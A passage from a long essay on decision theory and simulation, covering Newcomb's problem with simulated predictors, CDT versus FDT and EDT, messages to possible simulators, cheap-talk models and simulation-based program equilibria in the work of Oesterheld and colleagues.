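Now suppose that Omar uses only statistics. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might use library records, church membership or bowling scores and is right 80% of the time. Nobody simulates Ines, so her credence that she is simulated is zero, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Neal thinks this is the right answer, and he defends it with a simpler case in which Omar makes one prediction for the whole town. Omar fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box, and nobody's if most people take both. Ines knows that either 80% or 20% of the town takes one box, and she thinks these equally likely before she chooses. If she considers herself typical, taking one box should make her 80% confident that the opaque boxes are full, so a follower of EDT takes one. But everyone in the town finds the same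 thing in the opaque box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

Neal considers a statistical predictor who sorts people into groups only a more complicated version of this. A one-boxer can answer that the complication matters, because when Omar makes a separate forecast for each person, people who take one box leave with more money on average than people who take both.

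Suppose Ines is a short program, and Omar proves from her code, without running it, which option she will take. His prediction is as reliable as a simulation would be, but Ines can be certain that she is not in a simulation, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. If she follows CDT, Omar can prove that she will take both, and he leaves the opaque box empty. If she follows FDT, she takes one box whether Omar uses a simulation or a proof, because his prediction depends on what her decision procedure returns. The causal defence gives opposite advice for simulation and proof, even though the payoffs and the accuracy of the predictions are the same.

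Many predictors would use something between a proof and a full simulation, so a follower of CDT needs a test for which of these she could be. The test would have to settle whether she could be a rough model with no childhood memories, or a simulation that someone has encrypted. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that functions as a mind is a mind, whatever it is made of, so a detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who thinks that simulations feel nothing would conclude that she isn't one, and Neal says she should treat the prediction like a statistical one.

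The threshold is so low that she doesn't need to be confident about any of this. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that Omar simulates people and a 10% chance that such a simulation would be conscious. If, given both, she would think she was equally likely to be simulated or not, then her overall credence that she is simulated is 0.5%, about five times the threshold.

Neal also argues that a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate people in detail, because a choice can depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. This is plausible for people who are still making up their minds. But a reader called Wolfgang pointed out in a comment on Aaronson's post that if everyone knew Aaronson's argument, a predictor would only need to check whether the chooser accepted it.

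The argument also depends on how many simulations Omar runs. Suppose he runs three, each slightly random, and goes with the majority. Ines now has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, but her choice affects the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree. If every other version of her takes one box with probability p, then under CDT one box is better by

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

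When p is 1, this is −$250, so if Ines is sure that all the others take one box, she should take both. Neal finds a stable solution in which every version takes one box with a probability of about 0.99983. On average, this strategy earns the outside Ines eight cents more than always taking one box.

But the formula also gives −$250 when p is 0. If Ines expects every other version of her to take both boxes, CDT tells her to do the same, and the outside Ines goes home with $1,000. Being three times as likely to be simulated as not doesn't help her, because no single simulation can change the majority. This seems to me a more serious problem for the defence than selfishness, since it arises even when every Ines wants the same thing.

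### If she can tell which one she is

Omar has a practical reason to make the two rooms identical. Carlsmith imagines a case in which writing on the wall tells each chooser which one she is. The simulated Ines then takes one box for the sake of the outside Ines, who takes both, contrary to Omar's prediction, and leaves with $1,001,000. So a follower of CDT who can tell whether she is simulated does very well, but Omar is no longer a good predictor.

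A faint clue, such as a slightly odd shadow on the wall, would change Ines's credence little. If she starts with even odds, her credence that she is in a simulation falls to 1/1001 only when she sees something a thousand times more likely outside a simulation than in one.

Differences between the simulation and reality don't matter if they appear after the choice. When Aaronson returned to the subject in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated chooser would find when it opened the box. Another asked why the predictor wouldn't have ended the simulation by then, since he already had what he needed. The predictor could end the simulation or let it continue without affecting his prediction.

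### Does this rescue causal decision theory?

Carlsmith thinks your choice doesn't cause the prediction. His best evidence is the case of two selfish copies with a whiteboard and two buttons each. Ines may not know which copy she is, but under CDT she should keep the $1,000 either way.

Carlsmith's copies don't care only about the original's money. If they did, the defence would work. The copy would gain $1,000,000 for the original by sending the money, and the original would give up $1,000 by sending it, so the threshold would again be 1/1001. Carlsmith also thinks they should send the money even if one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, so that each knows which one he is.

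He also doubts that uncertainty about identity is what makes taking one box attractive. He imagines practising with play money before the real game. The opaque box is full whenever he takes only that box and empty whenever he takes both, however cleverly he tries to fool the predictor. After enough rounds, he would feel that he knew what each choice leads to, without having thought about simulations.

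The best reply is that CDT already gives the right answer in the other cases. Neal gives the same choice, with the same payoffs, to two embezzlers called Alice and Sue, who are not copies. If Alice thinks they are even slightly alike, EDT may require her to let Sue have the million. Her own choice would shift her estimate of Sue's by enough if her knowledge of such people were equivalent to having watched fewer than about a thousand of them, half of whom were generous. Neal thinks she should take the $1,000, because her decision now has no effect on Sue's, whatever made the two women alike.

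This is a good reply when the other party only resembles the chooser, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's objection about exact copies, whose choices can't differ. Neal sets aside computer programs, which are easy to copy exactly, because he takes Newcomb's problem to be about human beings. He also thinks it unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. So Carlsmith's case of selfish copies still counts against CDT, but the case of a single simulation whose inhabitant cares about the person outside does not.

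### A button that makes copies

In Neal's calculation, Ines learned nothing from her choice about which Ines she was, but she learns a great deal from it in *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a puzzle that the user pallas posted on the forum LessWrong. Ines sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer simulates a thousand identical copies of her, each at a computer that looks the same but can't simulate anyone. Every player knows the rules and wants to end up with as much money as possible for herself.

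| | The original receives | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "sim" | $10 | $2 |
| Presses "not sim" | $9 | $1 |

The players are identical, so they all press the same button. Nobody receives the $1, because the copies exist only if the original pressed "sim". The first version of the puzzle had payoffs of 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 units of utility.

Under CDT Ines presses "sim", which gets her a dollar more whoever she is. A follower of EDT first asks what each choice would tell her about herself. If she presses "sim", there are 1,001 players and she has a 1 in 1001 chance of being the original, so she should expect (10 + 1,000 × 2) / 1,001, or about $2.01. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she is the original and gets $9. She therefore presses "not sim". (The 1 in 1001 here is the chance of being the original, and has nothing to do with the threshold in Newcomb's problem.)

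Commenters disagreed about what timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's precursor to FDT, recommends. One added up everyone's utility, got 201 for "sim" against 0.9 for "not sim", and concluded that the theory recommends "sim", but this sum abandons the assumption that each player cares only about herself. Another noted that the theory requires picking the output with the best outcome, and asked for whom it should be best. FDT leaves the same question open. "Sim" is best for the original, while "not sim" has the higher average payoff per player.

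Yudkowsky retells a 2004 puzzle in which a choice is evidence about what the chooser is. A friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are robots without knowing it, and only robots have rockets in their heels that would let them carry him out. All robots in this position jump in, and almost no humans do. Jumping would therefore be good evidence that the jumper has rockets, but it wouldn't cause the jumper to have them.

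A commenter on pallas's puzzle argued that pressing "sim" lowers the payoff a player should expect only by making her unsure whether she is the original, without making her any worse off. Similarly, making everyone forget the strongest evidence for global warming would change how likely people thought a catastrophe was, but not how likely it really was. The commenter concluded that she should press "sim", and the argument is convincing. An original who presses "not sim" gets $9 instead of $10, and she would have been the original either way. A follower of EDT can point out that nearly everyone who presses "sim" gets $2. But if the program those players share had output "not sim", they wouldn't have received $9, because they would never have existed.

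The puzzle ends with a variant in which the computer runs the copies a year later. By the evidential reasoning, pressing "not sim" would then make Ines certain that it is this year and not next, which raises the question of whether she can choose what year it is.

Another commenter proposed reversing the copies' payoffs, so that they get, say, $2 for "not sim" and $1 for "sim". CDT then has no stable choice between the two buttons. If Ines expects to press "sim", she is probably a copy and should press "not sim", but if she expects to press "not sim", she is the original and should press "sim". She could instead press "sim" with some probability. If she gives every possible player equal weight, she is indifferent between the buttons when that probability is one in a thousand, because there is then one copy for each original on average.

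## Would simulators have to read a message for it to affect them?

Omar has always had a reason to find out what Ines chooses, because he built a gift or a game around her choice. Someone who writes to unknown simulators can't assume they have such a reason. Suppose Ines knows only that somebody may be running her world. She writes "please keep this world running" on the back of her card and hopes they see it.

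For the card to help, somebody outside must read it, understand it, and act differently because of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that anyone reads it is 1%, the chance that a reader understands it is 10%, and the chance that a reader who understands it changes course is 10%. The card then makes a difference with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If success is worth $100 to Ines, the card is worth a cent, and if success is worth $1,000,000, the card is worth $100. These values assume that any change would be for the better, but the card could also annoy its reader.

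*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, by Miller and Turchin, is a letter to a hypothetical AI that values only paperclips. Miller and Turchin suspect that this AI simulates our world to learn what kinds of AI a civilisation like ours builds, and they argue that humans could be useful to it, for instance by noticing its blind spots. A commenter asked whether an AI that saw the need for such simulations would not work out the letter's argument by itself. One of the two replied that the AI probably runs trillions of simulations and ignores almost everything in them, so the letter might slightly raise the chance that it learns of the argument.

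A letter has no causal effect on a reader who could work out its contents without reading it. Its author may still influence the reader acausally, as Ines influenced Omar when he forecast her bit, but only if the reader reasons about the author. A simulator who ignores almost everything in the author's world is unlikely to do so.

### What the simulators might look at

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* imagines people who run worlds with different physics and observe the creatures there in every detail. Patient observers with only one world would eventually find a message in it. But in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) conservatively estimates that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second. If each history contained one message to the simulators, they would receive about 32 trillion messages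 a year. They could look up any of them, but would read almost none.

Greene expects researchers to study trends. Someone who wants to know what caused the First World War would run a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and compare them. Suppose they look only at the share of a million runs in which war breaks out. Ines's card doesn't appear in that figure, and if she prevents the war in her own run, the share changes by one in a million. But if versions of her exist in a tenth of the runs and all prevent a war for the same reasons, the share can fall by ten percentage points. Each Ines causes only her own run's contribution to that fall, and her influence on the rest is acausal.

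Whether simulators read a message also depends on the scale at which they observe the simulated world. In the short story *Maya's Escape*, the heroine tries to send her world's overseers the words "let me out", which won't work if they monitor it only on a cosmic level, such as by studying the motion of galaxies.

Simulators could also have a program search every run for certain patterns, such as the word "simulation" or a list of prime numbers, and look only at the matches. Ines then has to guess what they search for. If there are 50 equally likely patterns and her card has room for five, her chance of a match is 10%. Other people will also guess the easy patterns, so messages that use them will face more competition. Miller and Turchin expect their reader to receive a steady stream of similar petitions.

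If the simulators are reconstructing their own past, they might only compare each run with the diaries and newspapers that survive from the original world. They would notice the card only if it matched or contradicted one of those records.

A message can also have side effects. If Ines covers every wall with writing, the program may need more memory, and Omar may notice the bill regardless of what she writes.

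### When simulators should ignore an appeal

Even if Omar reads the card and understands it, he may have no reason to believe it. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such talk is informative with the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company that has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability even if hers is low, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

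Ines's plea is like Sally's claim when the demanding job pays better. Suppose Omar wants to keep only worlds that will teach him something, and he thinks 20% of them will. Ines writes that hers will, but she wants to go on living either way, so she would write the same thing in a useless world. Omar should therefore still put the chance at 20% after reading her message. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, this holds in general. If a sender always prefers the same one of the receiver's two possible actions, her messages carry no information in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither party would gain by changing only their own.

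Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests only partly match the receiver's can still give rough information, by reporting only which range the truth lies in. Suppose the value of Ines's room to Omar is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He wants to run it for that number of hours, and she always wants 10 hours more. As in a version that Wolitzky works through, each of them suffers a loss proportional to the square of the difference between the actual time and the time they prefer. If Omar believed exact figures, Ines would add 10 to hers. But she can truthfully tell him whether the value is below or above 30. He then runs the room for 15 or 65 hours, the averages of the two ranges. When the value is exactly 30, she wants 40 hours, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she gains nothing by lying. If she wanted at least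 25 extra hours instead of 10, she could not tell him anything informative.

A sender who always wants the same thing can still be credible about comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so she has no reason to lie about which good is better. If she tells the buyer which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, Omar could believe Ines about which of two events in her world is more worth watching, but he shouldn't take her word that either is worth his time.

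Omar may also be able to check what she writes. He could inspect her memory, or she could put a mathematical proof on the card, which would be convincing no matter who sent it. Miller and Turchin would have a stronger case if they pointed out one of the AI's blind spots instead of offering to look for some, because a simulator who can look up everything himself needs such a letter only to tell him where to look.

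Farrell and Rabin note that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver treats all talk as noise, so the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful. They find this absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Simulators who recreate their own ancestors would share a language with them, but simulators of creatures with alien physics might have to learn the creatures' language first. Few would do that just to read a petition.

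The theory is about information, so it leaves out the possibility that a letter might change a reader's mind without telling them anything new. Omar could know every fact about Ines and never have considered whether switching her off would wrong her. If he is the sort of person who cares, a card that made him think about it could change his mind.

### What the simulators might want

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson guesses at simulators' motives from the reasons people make simulations today, and thinks most historical simulations might exist for entertainment. He imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, planned to run for one night so that a guest from the future can attend. If the guest wanders off into the city, the program may erase the people at the party and create others on the street. If he gets bored, the simulation may end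 early. A simulated partygoer who knew this and wanted to live should discourage people from leaving and make sure everyone has a good time. She would influence the simulators without writing to them, because they are already watching whether the guest enjoys himself.

Hanson extends this to people who only suspect that they are simulated. He says they should be entertaining, try to take part in pivotal events, and keep famous people interested, since a descendant might be playing one of them. But he thinks simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their recorded history, which is a reason not to be more dramatic than one's counterpart in the original world. He qualifies most of this advice with "all else equal" and doesn't say how to weigh one piece against another.

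Being let out is a more ambitious aim than being kept running. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, by Wei Dai, lists several motives simulators might have for releasing the people they simulate: altruism or other moral considerations, acausal trade, and practical reasons such as wanting someone to talk to or play with. (In acausal trade, parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each expects the other to do the same.) A simulator who wants company might use Ines's letter to judge what she would be like to talk to. An altruist would probably already have decided whether to release her, unless the letter raised something he had overlooked. A trader would care about what she would do in return, which he has to predict whether or not she writes.

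Greene's researchers have a motive for ending a simulation. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage proposed looking in the spectrum of high-energy cosmic rays for signs that our universe is a simulation. Greene argues that finding such signs could end our world. Researchers who want to know how history would have gone if some event had been different can't use a run in which people discover that they are simulated and change course because of it, so they might shut it down. He compares the experiment to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Finding nothing would show very little, because a good simulation could hide its traces.

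By this reasoning, a letter to the simulators is safer than an experiment. Greene exempts philosophical argument because people would argue the same way in an unsimulated world, and they would write the same letters there too. Hanson even suggests that it might be a problem if too few people said they were probably simulated. But a recognisable reply couldn't occur in an unsimulated history, so the researchers Greene describes would have a strong reason not to send one.

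Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) objects that a civilisation running thousands or millions of universes would see the same experiments proposed repeatedly. The civilisation could correct the mismatch that would reveal the simulation, or make the experiments return false results, instead of destroying every universe that reached that stage. It would probably also be interested in what simulated people think about simulation, having wondered whether it was simulated itself. Greene replies to a similar suggestion that large changes to physical laws or to people's psychology would make a run useless for research. That is true of large changes, but a false reading on one instrument is a small change. People who learned that they were simulated would also still need to bring in harvests and avoid wars, so a researcher studying harvests might keep the run.

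Greene can answer that even a small risk is too much. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of ending a world of eight billion people would kill 8,000 people on average. But other simulators might be studying how civilisations discover what they are, and might end simulations in which nobody tries to find out. Greene grants that some simulations could have this purpose. He also says his argument differs from Pascal's wager because its stakes are finite and everything depends on the evidence for each possibility. So he needs evidence that simulators are more likely to end a world for investigating than for failing to investigate. He only extrapolates from present research practice, which is weak evidence about people able to simulate a world.

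### Writing records for later simulators

*Simulationist sympathetic magic*, a forum post, proposes a trick for people whose descendants may reconstruct them from surviving records. Before going for a walk, a woman firmly resolves to write in her diary that a bird landed in her hand to eat a crust, whether or not one does. Simulators who rely on the diary will later include the bird, so she becomes more likely to experience it. The author concedes that the trick can't break known physical laws or produce events that would leave many other traces, and says she must never write down that she is trying it.

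Suppose the original Ines lived at the base level and wrote such an entry, and her distant descendant Omar has the diary. He starts 1,000 runs of her walk. A bird lands in 100 of them, and the simulated Ines records it each time. The diary's effect depends on which runs Omar keeps and on what she writes when no bird lands.

| Omar keeps a run if | With no bird, she writes the entry | Runs kept | Kept runs with a bird |
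|---|---|---|---|
| the bird lands | (makes no difference) | 100 | 100% |
| the entry appears | never | 100 | 100% |
| the entry appears | half the time | 550 | 18% |
| the entry appears | always | 1,000 | 10% |

If Omar takes the diary as true and discards every run that contradicts it, every run he keeps has the bird. If he requires only that the entry appear, the effect depends on whether Ines is honest. A simulated Ines who is using the trick writes the entry whether or not there is a bird, so requiring the entry doesn't make birds more common. A commenter on the post made this objection and concluded that false notes work only in simulations where the writer is different enough that she wouldn't have written them. A more accurate copy therefore weakens the influence, whereas in most acausal arguments it strengthens it.

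Even the 100% in the first row overstates the benefit, because a thousand Ineses set out on the walk and only 100 met a bird. Another commenter describes life in such a simulation as random death with occasional survival. Omar could keep starting runs until he had 1,000 with a bird, but he would need about 10,000 attempts and would discard about 9,000 of them. If he edited a bird into each run instead, the trick would help Ines without his having to discard any runs.

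The original Ines influences Omar causally because he reads her diary, but she gets no bird herself. The simulated Ines can't change a diary that Omar already holds. If she reasons as the original did, her resolution matches the one that produced the diary, so any influence she has over his selection rule is acausal. She may also have a causal reason to write the entry. If Omar deletes every run without it, she has to write it to survive, whether or not she saw a bird.

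Matching many records this way would take a huge amount of computation. If a diary mentioned 20 independent events, each with a 10% chance, only one run in 10^20 would contain them all. A run that starts in 2000 also soon drifts away from the original. As one commenter points out, an entry about dinner with a girlfriend is no use if the simulated diarist narrowly missed meeting her a year earlier. Another commenter suggests Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical method that would hold the recorded facts fixed and repeatedly redraw the rest of history until the whole was plausible. Given enough time, it would produce the same percentages as the table, so the objection about honesty would still apply.

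### Could a simulated agent recognise a reply?

Suppose Omar reads the card and answers by making words appear on the wall. There is an argument that Ines could never know they came from him. Whatever she sees, many possible agents in different worlds see the same thing. A few of them are looking at a simulator's message. The others are dreaming, have forgotten writing the words themselves, are the victims of a prank, or have run into some unknown physical effect. Minds go wrong in so many ways that these others always outnumber the few who are seeing a real message. On this view, simulators can alter a simulated world as much as they like, but the people inside will never have good reason to think that anyone is talking to them.

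If the existence of other explanations were enough to prevent communication, nobody could communicate with anybody. Even a letter from Ines's sister is consistent with a dream, a forgery or a failure of memory. How much Ines should believe each explanation depends on how likely it was beforehand and how well it predicts the words she sees. She knows that her sister exists and writes letters, whereas she has little reason to expect a letter from Omar. She therefore needs much stronger evidence for a reply from him, but that doesn't make such evidence impossible.

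Suppose she thinks of a six-digit number, tells nobody, and asks for it to appear on the wall. The next morning it is there. Beforehand, she thought there was a one in a million chance that a simulator would do this, and the same chance that a prankster would write a number and guess right. If those were the only explanations, she should now think there is a 50% chance that it is a reply. But if there was also a 1 in 10,000 chance that she would write the number herself while half asleep, that explanation is a hundred times likelier than a reply, and she should put the chance of a reply at about 1%. A longer number would rule out lucky guesses but not sleepwalking. She would learn more by filming the wall, or by asking for the solution to a problem that nobody in her world can solve but anyone can check.

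Miller and Turchin ask the AI for a different kind of sign, a discreet but unmistakable signal that it exists, such as a large improvement in their wealth, health or intelligence. This is a poor test, because people also become rich for ordinary reasons. If someone in their position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an ordinary windfall in a given year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one from a simulator, a windfall should make them only about 9% confident that a simulator has replied. A commenter on their letter adds that an intervention mustn't interfere with whatever the simulation exists to find out, so it would have to be historically insignificant and happen where neither scientists nor journalists would document it. Such an intervention would be especially easy to attribute to ordinary causes.

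## Can two isolated worlds communicate by simulating each other's inhabitants?

Omar could make words appear on Ines's wall because he was running her world. Suppose instead that he isn't running it and that no signal can pass between their worlds. A thought experiment from an online forum is about whether they could still hold a conversation.

### Two conversations with one transcript

Ines lives in the first world with a stand-in for Omar, and Omar lives in the second with a stand-in for Ines. Each stand-in has a simpler mind than the original, but it provably gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. In the forum post, the complex minds of Ines and Omar consist of physical fields with some redundancy. For example, the overall sign of a field might change how the agent feels without changing what it says.

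Ines says hello to Omar's stand-in. In the other world, her stand-in says hello to Omar, because it has had the same inputs as her. Omar answers, and his stand-in gives Ines the same answer. The next inputs therefore match too, and the two transcripts stay identical line by line, like the writing on the two whiteboards. Ines was reading her own handwriting on the whiteboard, but now she hears sentences that she didn't choose and that Omar is saying in his world.

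Sound travels only between Ines and the stand-in beside her, so causally there are two separate conversations. The original account of the thought experiment treats this as communication between the worlds, but leaves open whether the complex agents are talking to each other or the simple ones are talking through them. The transcript would be the same either way, so it can't settle the question. The distinction hardly matters under FDT. Ines and her stand-in compute the same function from what they hear to what they say, so she should choose each sentence as if she were choosing it in both worlds.

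She can convey anything except what distinguishes her from her stand-in. If she announced that her field felt positive, the stand-in would announce it too, though it has no such field. She would also have said it if her field had been negative.

A sceptic can say that Ines is talking only to the stand-in, however closely it tracks Omar. The author considers this reasonable for a follower of CDT, but thinks that Ines might get good results only if she acts as though she had a link to Omar. Suppose she wants more trees in both worlds. If she persuades the stand-in to plant one, Omar plants one too, because he has heard the same words from Ines's stand-in. Under FDT she can count both trees as results of her choice, but under CDT she can count only one.

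The match between the conversations is also fragile. If a colleague interrupts Ines and nobody interrupts her stand-in, the stand-in may soon say things she doesn't. The author suggests that the two worlds could be halves of a single deterministic universe that split symmetrically long before either agent evolved, so that everything matches except the agents' inner states. That would keep the transcripts aligned, but the worlds would then share a past, as the author admits, and the matching transcripts would have a common cause.

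### What the stand-in can tell her

One commenter thinks "communication" is the wrong word, because a stand-in can tell Ines only what her own knowledge already implies. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that people in the other world have discovered a cure for some disease. If she builds a stand-in at random from the worlds she considers possible, it will report a cure half the time, so its report shouldn't change her estimate. If she always builds one that reports a cure, she will be wrong whenever they don't have one, and she can't be sure of building the right one unless she already knows the answer.

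The author replies that in the thought experiment, Ines doesn't design Omar's stand-in. Background facts about the worlds, which she can take as known, guarantee that it matches Omar. Even if those facts determine everything Omar will say, she may not have worked it out.

The two sides use different meanings of "information". In the statistical sense, a message carries information only if it could have been different given everything the reader already knows. If Ines knows the stand-in's program and all its inputs, its answer could not have been different, so it carries zero bits. But this measure assumes a reader who immediately sees every consequence of what she knows. Ines could have a program that prints the millionth digit of pi and still give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. When she runs it, she becomes certain of the digit, even though she has learned nothing about which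 possible world she lives in. A conversation with a reliable stand-in can surprise her in the same way.

The commenter also says that simulating a mind that knows the digit is at least as hard as calculating the digit. That is true of pi, but the stand-in is simpler than Omar, so Ines can get his answer from it with less computation than his mind needs.

Even a perfect stand-in can't tell her how a truly random coin landed in Omar's world this morning. All her statistical information about Omar came with the guarantee that the stand-in matches him. If the guarantee rests on a shared past, that information reached her by an ordinary causal path before the worlds separated. The conversation only helps her work out what the information implies.

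### The regress and how to stop it

So far, Ines and Omar have been given their stand-ins. If they must instead make the stand-ins by simulating each other, Ines's simulation of Omar has to include his simulation of her, which has to include her simulation of him, and so on.

Two short programs playing a prisoner's dilemma illustrate the problem. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each program runs the other and copies its move. The first program calls the second, which calls the first again, and so on, so neither returns an answer.

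Game theorists call this kind of contest a program game. The players submit programs, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the 1980s researchers found a program that can sustain cooperation by cooperating with exact copies of itself and defecting against everything else. But if one of two such programs has an extra space in its code, they defect against each other.

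Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a more robust program. It cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose Ines and Omar both submit this program with e = 0.1. Ines's program has a 10% chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise it runs Omar's, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise runs hers. Eventually one run cooperates without running the other program. Each run above it copies that move, so Ines's program cooperates too. The average number of runs, counting the first, is 1/e, or ten. The chance of needing more than 44 is just under 1%.

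Omar might be tempted to submit a program that always defects. Ines's program would cooperate with probability e and otherwise copy his defection, so on average he would get

3e + 1 × (1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

He gets 2 if he submits the same program as Ines. Defecting is therefore better only if e is above 1/2, and at e = 0.1 he would get 1.2. Defecting occasionally doesn't help either when e is below 1/2. If his program defects against hers with probability d, he gets 2 − (1 − 2e)d on average, which is less than 2. The limit on e depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for e up to 2/3, according to Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

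A smaller e gives a defector less to exploit but makes the program take longer to finish. At e = 0.01, it needs a hundred runs on average, nearly all of which go back and forth to no purpose. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) calls this a little wasteful, and Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation to looking back one round.

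Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how bad this is. Omar might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. Ines's program then can't safely defect against the unconditional cooperator, because it may be in a simulation that Omar's other program is running to determine whether to cooperate with it.

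The computers running these programs don't need to be connected while the programs run, but each program needs the other's code beforehand. If the players exchanged their code, they have already communicated causally. If they couldn't, Ines has to infer what kind of program Omar would write, and she again needs some guarantee that her simulation matches him.

### When the two sides imagine different exchanges

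Even if Ines has the right code, the exchange in her computer isn't the same as the one in Omar's, because each computer draws its own random numbers. Hers might stop after three runs and his after twenty. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, this difference doesn't change the outcome, because both exchanges end in cooperation.

With three players, a lack of shared randomness can do a lot of harm. Suppose Ines and Omar want to deter Vera from cheating, but can punish her only if they both act. Vera's program cheats with a small probability. In Ines's simulation, Vera cheats and Omar joins Ines in punishing her. In Omar's simulation, nobody cheats. So Ines carries out her half of the punishment while Omar keeps cooperating. Oesterheld told Filan that without shared randomness the simulated exchange is "complete fiction".

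A third player also brings back the problem of programs that never finish. Each program now has two opponents to simulate, so with e = 0.1 every run starts 1.8 others on average. At the tenth level there would be about 357 runs on average, and the number would keep growing with each level.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) overcomes these limits with a different kind of program. In the version with shared randomness, every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A run checks the first number and stops if it is below e. Otherwise it deletes that number and passes the rest of the list to the runs it starts. If e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, every branch stops at the third number. Ines and Omar now see the same simulated history, so they can punish Vera together. These programs can sustain any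 feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit her to by punishing her. Without a shared list, the stable outcomes are much harder to describe.

The players have to coordinate more closely because everyone must use the same list in the same way. Two isolated worlds could share a random list only if they got it from a common source. The digits of pi wouldn't be a safe substitute, because a program could recognise which digits it had received and tell whether it was running in a simulation. It could then cooperate in simulations and defect outside them.

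### Watching one simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes games in which the players watch the same simulation instead of each running their own. Before two players, Ines and Omar, choose their moves, a device simulates them playing the game and shows them what happened.

A single simulation wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who had just watched one would know they were outside it and couldn't affect the other's move, so both would defect. The simulated players therefore need a device as well. Each time players use a device, it runs a simulation with probability p and otherwise makes them choose immediately. The players in the deepest simulation move first, the players one level up see those moves and then make their own, and so on up to the real players.

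The basic model assumes that p is the same at every level, that the players can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, and that only the real moves determine the payoffs. Simulated players want the real ones to do well and care about nothing in their own world. Kovarik and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the game is equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Anything stable in the repeated game is therefore stable here too, including mutual cooperation if p is high enough.

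Suppose Ines has watched some simulations and is about to move. The chance that she is real is 1 − p, and the chance that she is n levels down in a simulation is pⁿ(1 − p), however many simulations she has seen. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities in general, but most standard methods give the same answer here, because the players see any given number of simulations at most once in each game.

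Suppose also that both players cooperate unless a simulation has shown somebody defecting. If Ines is real, defecting gets her 3 instead of 2. If she is simulated, the players above her will see the defection and defect too, so the real Ines will get 1 instead of 2. Cooperating is at least as good when

2 ≥ 3(1 − p) + 1 × p

2p ≥ 1

p ≥ 1/2.

With p = 0.99, defecting is worth only 1.02.

As in Newcomb's problem with a simulated chooser, this influence is causal, so someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and cares about the real payoffs can accept the argument. But Ines and Omar need a device they can both watch, which they couldn't have if their worlds were isolated.

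A known limit on the number of simulations also undermines cooperation. If the device can run at most three simulations and Ines has seen three, she knows she is real and defects. Players who have seen two know that anybody above them will defect whatever they do, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest. In the prisoner's dilemma this removes all cooperation, though some other games still allow it.

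The device also doesn't guarantee a fair result. One player could use the threat of defecting from then on to force the other to accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device voluntarily, and therefore only when everyone expects to gain from it.

The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice is that the players can't tell whether they are in a simulation, but it is easy to satisfy when the players are programs that receive very little input. Suppose Alice and Bob will each give up to $100,000 to a charity, depending on what the other gives. Each writes a program that takes a list of simulated donations and returns an amount. Cecile, a trusted third party, runs the simulations and makes the final payments. A program can't tell from the list whether its answer will move real money. If the programs had to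 log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, Cecile would also have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

### Proofs instead of simulations

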